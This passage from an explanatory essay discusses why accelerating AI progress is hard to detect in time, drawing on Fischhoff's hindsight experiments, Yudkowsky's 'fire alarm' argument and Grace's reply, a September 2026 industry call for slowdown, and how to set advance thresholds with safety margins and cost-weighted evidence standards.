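Statistics account for only part of these delays. Ho and colleagues had to build their index before anyone could find a bend in it. Kwa, West and colleagues already suspected faster growth in March 2025, nine months earlier, but on a different measure and with less confidence. METR could not start work on Anthropic's records until the company gave it access.

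Amodei's delay is the shortest, as one would expect from someone who sees unreleased models, but his essay includes no measurement to support his date for the change, which is more than half a year later than METR's. He may have noticed the first acceleration late, or he may have noticed a second one, since METR also thought some growth rates had risen again recently.

The table leaves out any change that nobody has spotted yet, so typical delays may be longer. It also leaves out false alarms.

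### Disagreement about definitions

More data will not settle a dispute about how to define a threshold. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. By September 2026, its leaders and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were openly invoking the arrival of AGI, according to PJ Media's *AI Companies and Designers Begging the Government to Force Them to Slow* (2026). A few months earlier, the median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel had been 2050, under a much stricter definition.

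The recession committee faced a smaller version of this problem in 2020. Its usual definition requires a decline lasting more than a few months, and nobody knew in June whether this one would. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020) explains that the committee gave more weight to how deep and widespread the decline was, and called it a recession even though it might prove brief. The committee also discounted its preferred employment survey, which counted workers on paid leave as employed. These judgements ended the argument because economists accept the committee's authority, but no one has comparable authority over AI thresholds.

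### Why turning points look obvious afterwards

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of hindsight in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). His participants read a passage about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which could have ended in four ways. One group did not learn how the war ended, while each of four other groups read that a different outcome was the true one. Everyone then judged how likely each outcome had been, given the events in the passage.

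People who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21% and 38%. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and the effect persisted. Participants did not realise how much knowing the outcome had changed their view of the evidence.

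If an AI catastrophe occurred in 2028, the benchmark results of 2026 would look like unmistakable warnings, but they would look like hype if progress stalled instead. Forecasters can guard against this hindsight bias by writing down their probabilities in advance, along with the results that would change them.

### The argument that there will be no fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no sign of AGI would be clear enough for everyone to accept until AGI was running. He began with a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. When three students sat together, five groups out of eight did nothing, even after the smoke made them cough. Students sitting with two actors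 who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

Yudkowsky argues that each person tries to look calm while checking whether the others are worried, so everyone sees calm faces. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false. But it makes leaving socially acceptable, since everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that signs of advanced AI would accumulate without any of them producing general agreement that it was close. This is partly because even inventors misjudge how close they are, since not knowing how to do something feels much the same whether the answer is two years away or 50. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that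 a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one.

Each AI milestone can also be read either as progress towards general intelligence or as evidence that the task did not require it. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but mostly that a machine could play chess without general intelligence. The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists Go, the Turing test and creating art among later milestones that some people had expected to show that AGI was imminent. AI reached these milestones, but people still did not agree that AGI was imminent.

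Yudkowsky concluded that people who wait for certainty will act too late. He suggested a test for anyone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years but feels too unsure to act. They should imagine that everyone else gave the same estimate and thought acting was right. If they would then feel ready to act, fear of looking foolish is holding them back.

Yudkowsky chose Wright and Fermi as examples and does not count the inventors who judged their progress correctly. Fermi's case also supports the more hopeful view that an insider with the right measurement can have a warning the public lacks. By the last months he knew a chain reaction was coming because he was measuring the pile as it grew, though hardly anyone outside the project knew.

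### Katja Grace's reply

Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but doubted that alarms work as he described, even for fires. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, an alarm was also ringing, and people who were with others stayed where they were. She thinks alarms help mostly because they wake people, because the noise is unbearable, or because someone in authority expects everyone to leave.

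She also found few historical equivalents of a fire alarm. Concern about the ozone layer began with a few scientists and spread as evidence accumulated. Biologists' worries about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, grew similarly and led to a safety conference. Embarrassment slows this process but does not stop it. She therefore advised people to keep following the evidence and correct for the general bias towards calm, rather than assume they would never see a usable sign.

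Grace added that people build fire alarms. Long before a fire, somebody decides how much smoke should set off the alarm and what everyone must do when it rings. Deciding that early lets them choose a cautious rule without looking frightened.

### The alarm of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". One of his posts had more than 172 million views, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Amodei's essay came four days later, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

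The build-up fits Grace's account. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) mentions a call from Anthropic in June to slow or suspend development, a similar suggestion from Altman in late July, and the employees' petition. Another Anthropic researcher had resigned in February, warning that the "world is in peril" (Financial Express, *‘I resigned from Anthropic’*, 2026), but with far less effect. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) compares such warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He thinks the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's result on Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about fluid flow, had since dried the ground out.

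Other details support Yudkowsky. Coxon wrote that executives who sounded measured in public expressed fear in private, which is how the students in the smoky room behaved. The silence ended because one person resigned, not because of a new test result. Agreement also did not extend beyond the industry, whereas a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense would have made action uncontroversial. Trump called the warnings a hoax, House Speaker Mike Johnson said industries could regulate themselves, and National Review suspected the leading companies of wanting to entrench their position.

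He expected the heads of major AI research groups to keep dismissing fears of catastrophe until the end, but in September several of them asked for a slowdown. He also expected any general panic to be unrelated to real progress, but this one came while AI research was speeding up, according to METR's later estimate. These predictions look poor so far, though neither has been disproved, because nobody knows how far away AGI is by his definition.

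For the same reason, nobody can yet say whether the alarm came early or late. Time titled its account *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) a week after Coxon resigned, while the recession committee would have waited longer before declaring a turning point.

### Acting before anyone is sure

A government can avoid some of the delay by setting a threshold in advance. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending people money automatically once the three-month average unemployment rate was half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. Her rule would have signalled the recessions of 2007 and 2020 before the committee that dates US recessions announced them, though it also seems to have given a false alarm in 2024. A comparable rule for AI would have to specify the measure, who takes it and how strong the evidence must be. Otherwise, people would start arguing about definitions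 only when the threshold was crossed.

The line also needs a safety margin. Suppose again that danger begins at a time horizon of 40 hours. A well-prepared government needs three months to measure a new model and another six to respond. If the horizon doubles every six months, it doubles one and a half times in those nine months, so the line should be set at about 14 hours. But suppose the doubling time has already fallen to 3.6 months and nobody has noticed. Models then go from 14 hours to 40 in 5.4 months, and the response comes more than three months late.

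Since a speed-up can take a year to detect, the margin should allow for faster progress than the data have yet established. At 3.6 months per doubling, the trigger would be at about 7 hours, or 3.5 hours if the measurements might be too low by a factor of two. This caution may also make the rule take effect too soon. If the trigger is at 7 hours and progress slows to one doubling a year, the rule would be in force 21 months before the danger.

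How much evidence officials should demand depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. In the illustrative case of the index, suppose they must decide after eight months, with data on five models, and think there is a 10% chance that the pace has doubled. Acting needlessly would cost $1 billion, and failing to act on a real change would cost $10 billion.

| Evidence required | Chance of a false alarm if nothing changed | Chance of missing a real change | Expected cost of mistakes |
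|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard errors | 2% | 72% | About $740 million |
| One standard error | 16% | 34% | About $485 million |

The second rule's expected cost is 0.9 × 0.16 × $1 billion plus 0.1 × 0.34 × $10 billion, or $484 million. It is the better rule even though it gives seven times as many false alarms as the first when nothing has changed. Both rules are better than ignoring the data, since the expected cost is $900 million for always acting and $1 billion for never acting.

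The weaker standard is better here as long as a miss is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as a false alarm. That is probably the case if a false alarm leads to extra reporting or a 60-day wait and a miss leads to a serious accident. A long halt to the whole industry does far more harm when it proves unnecessary, so the same five models might justify the wait but not the halt.
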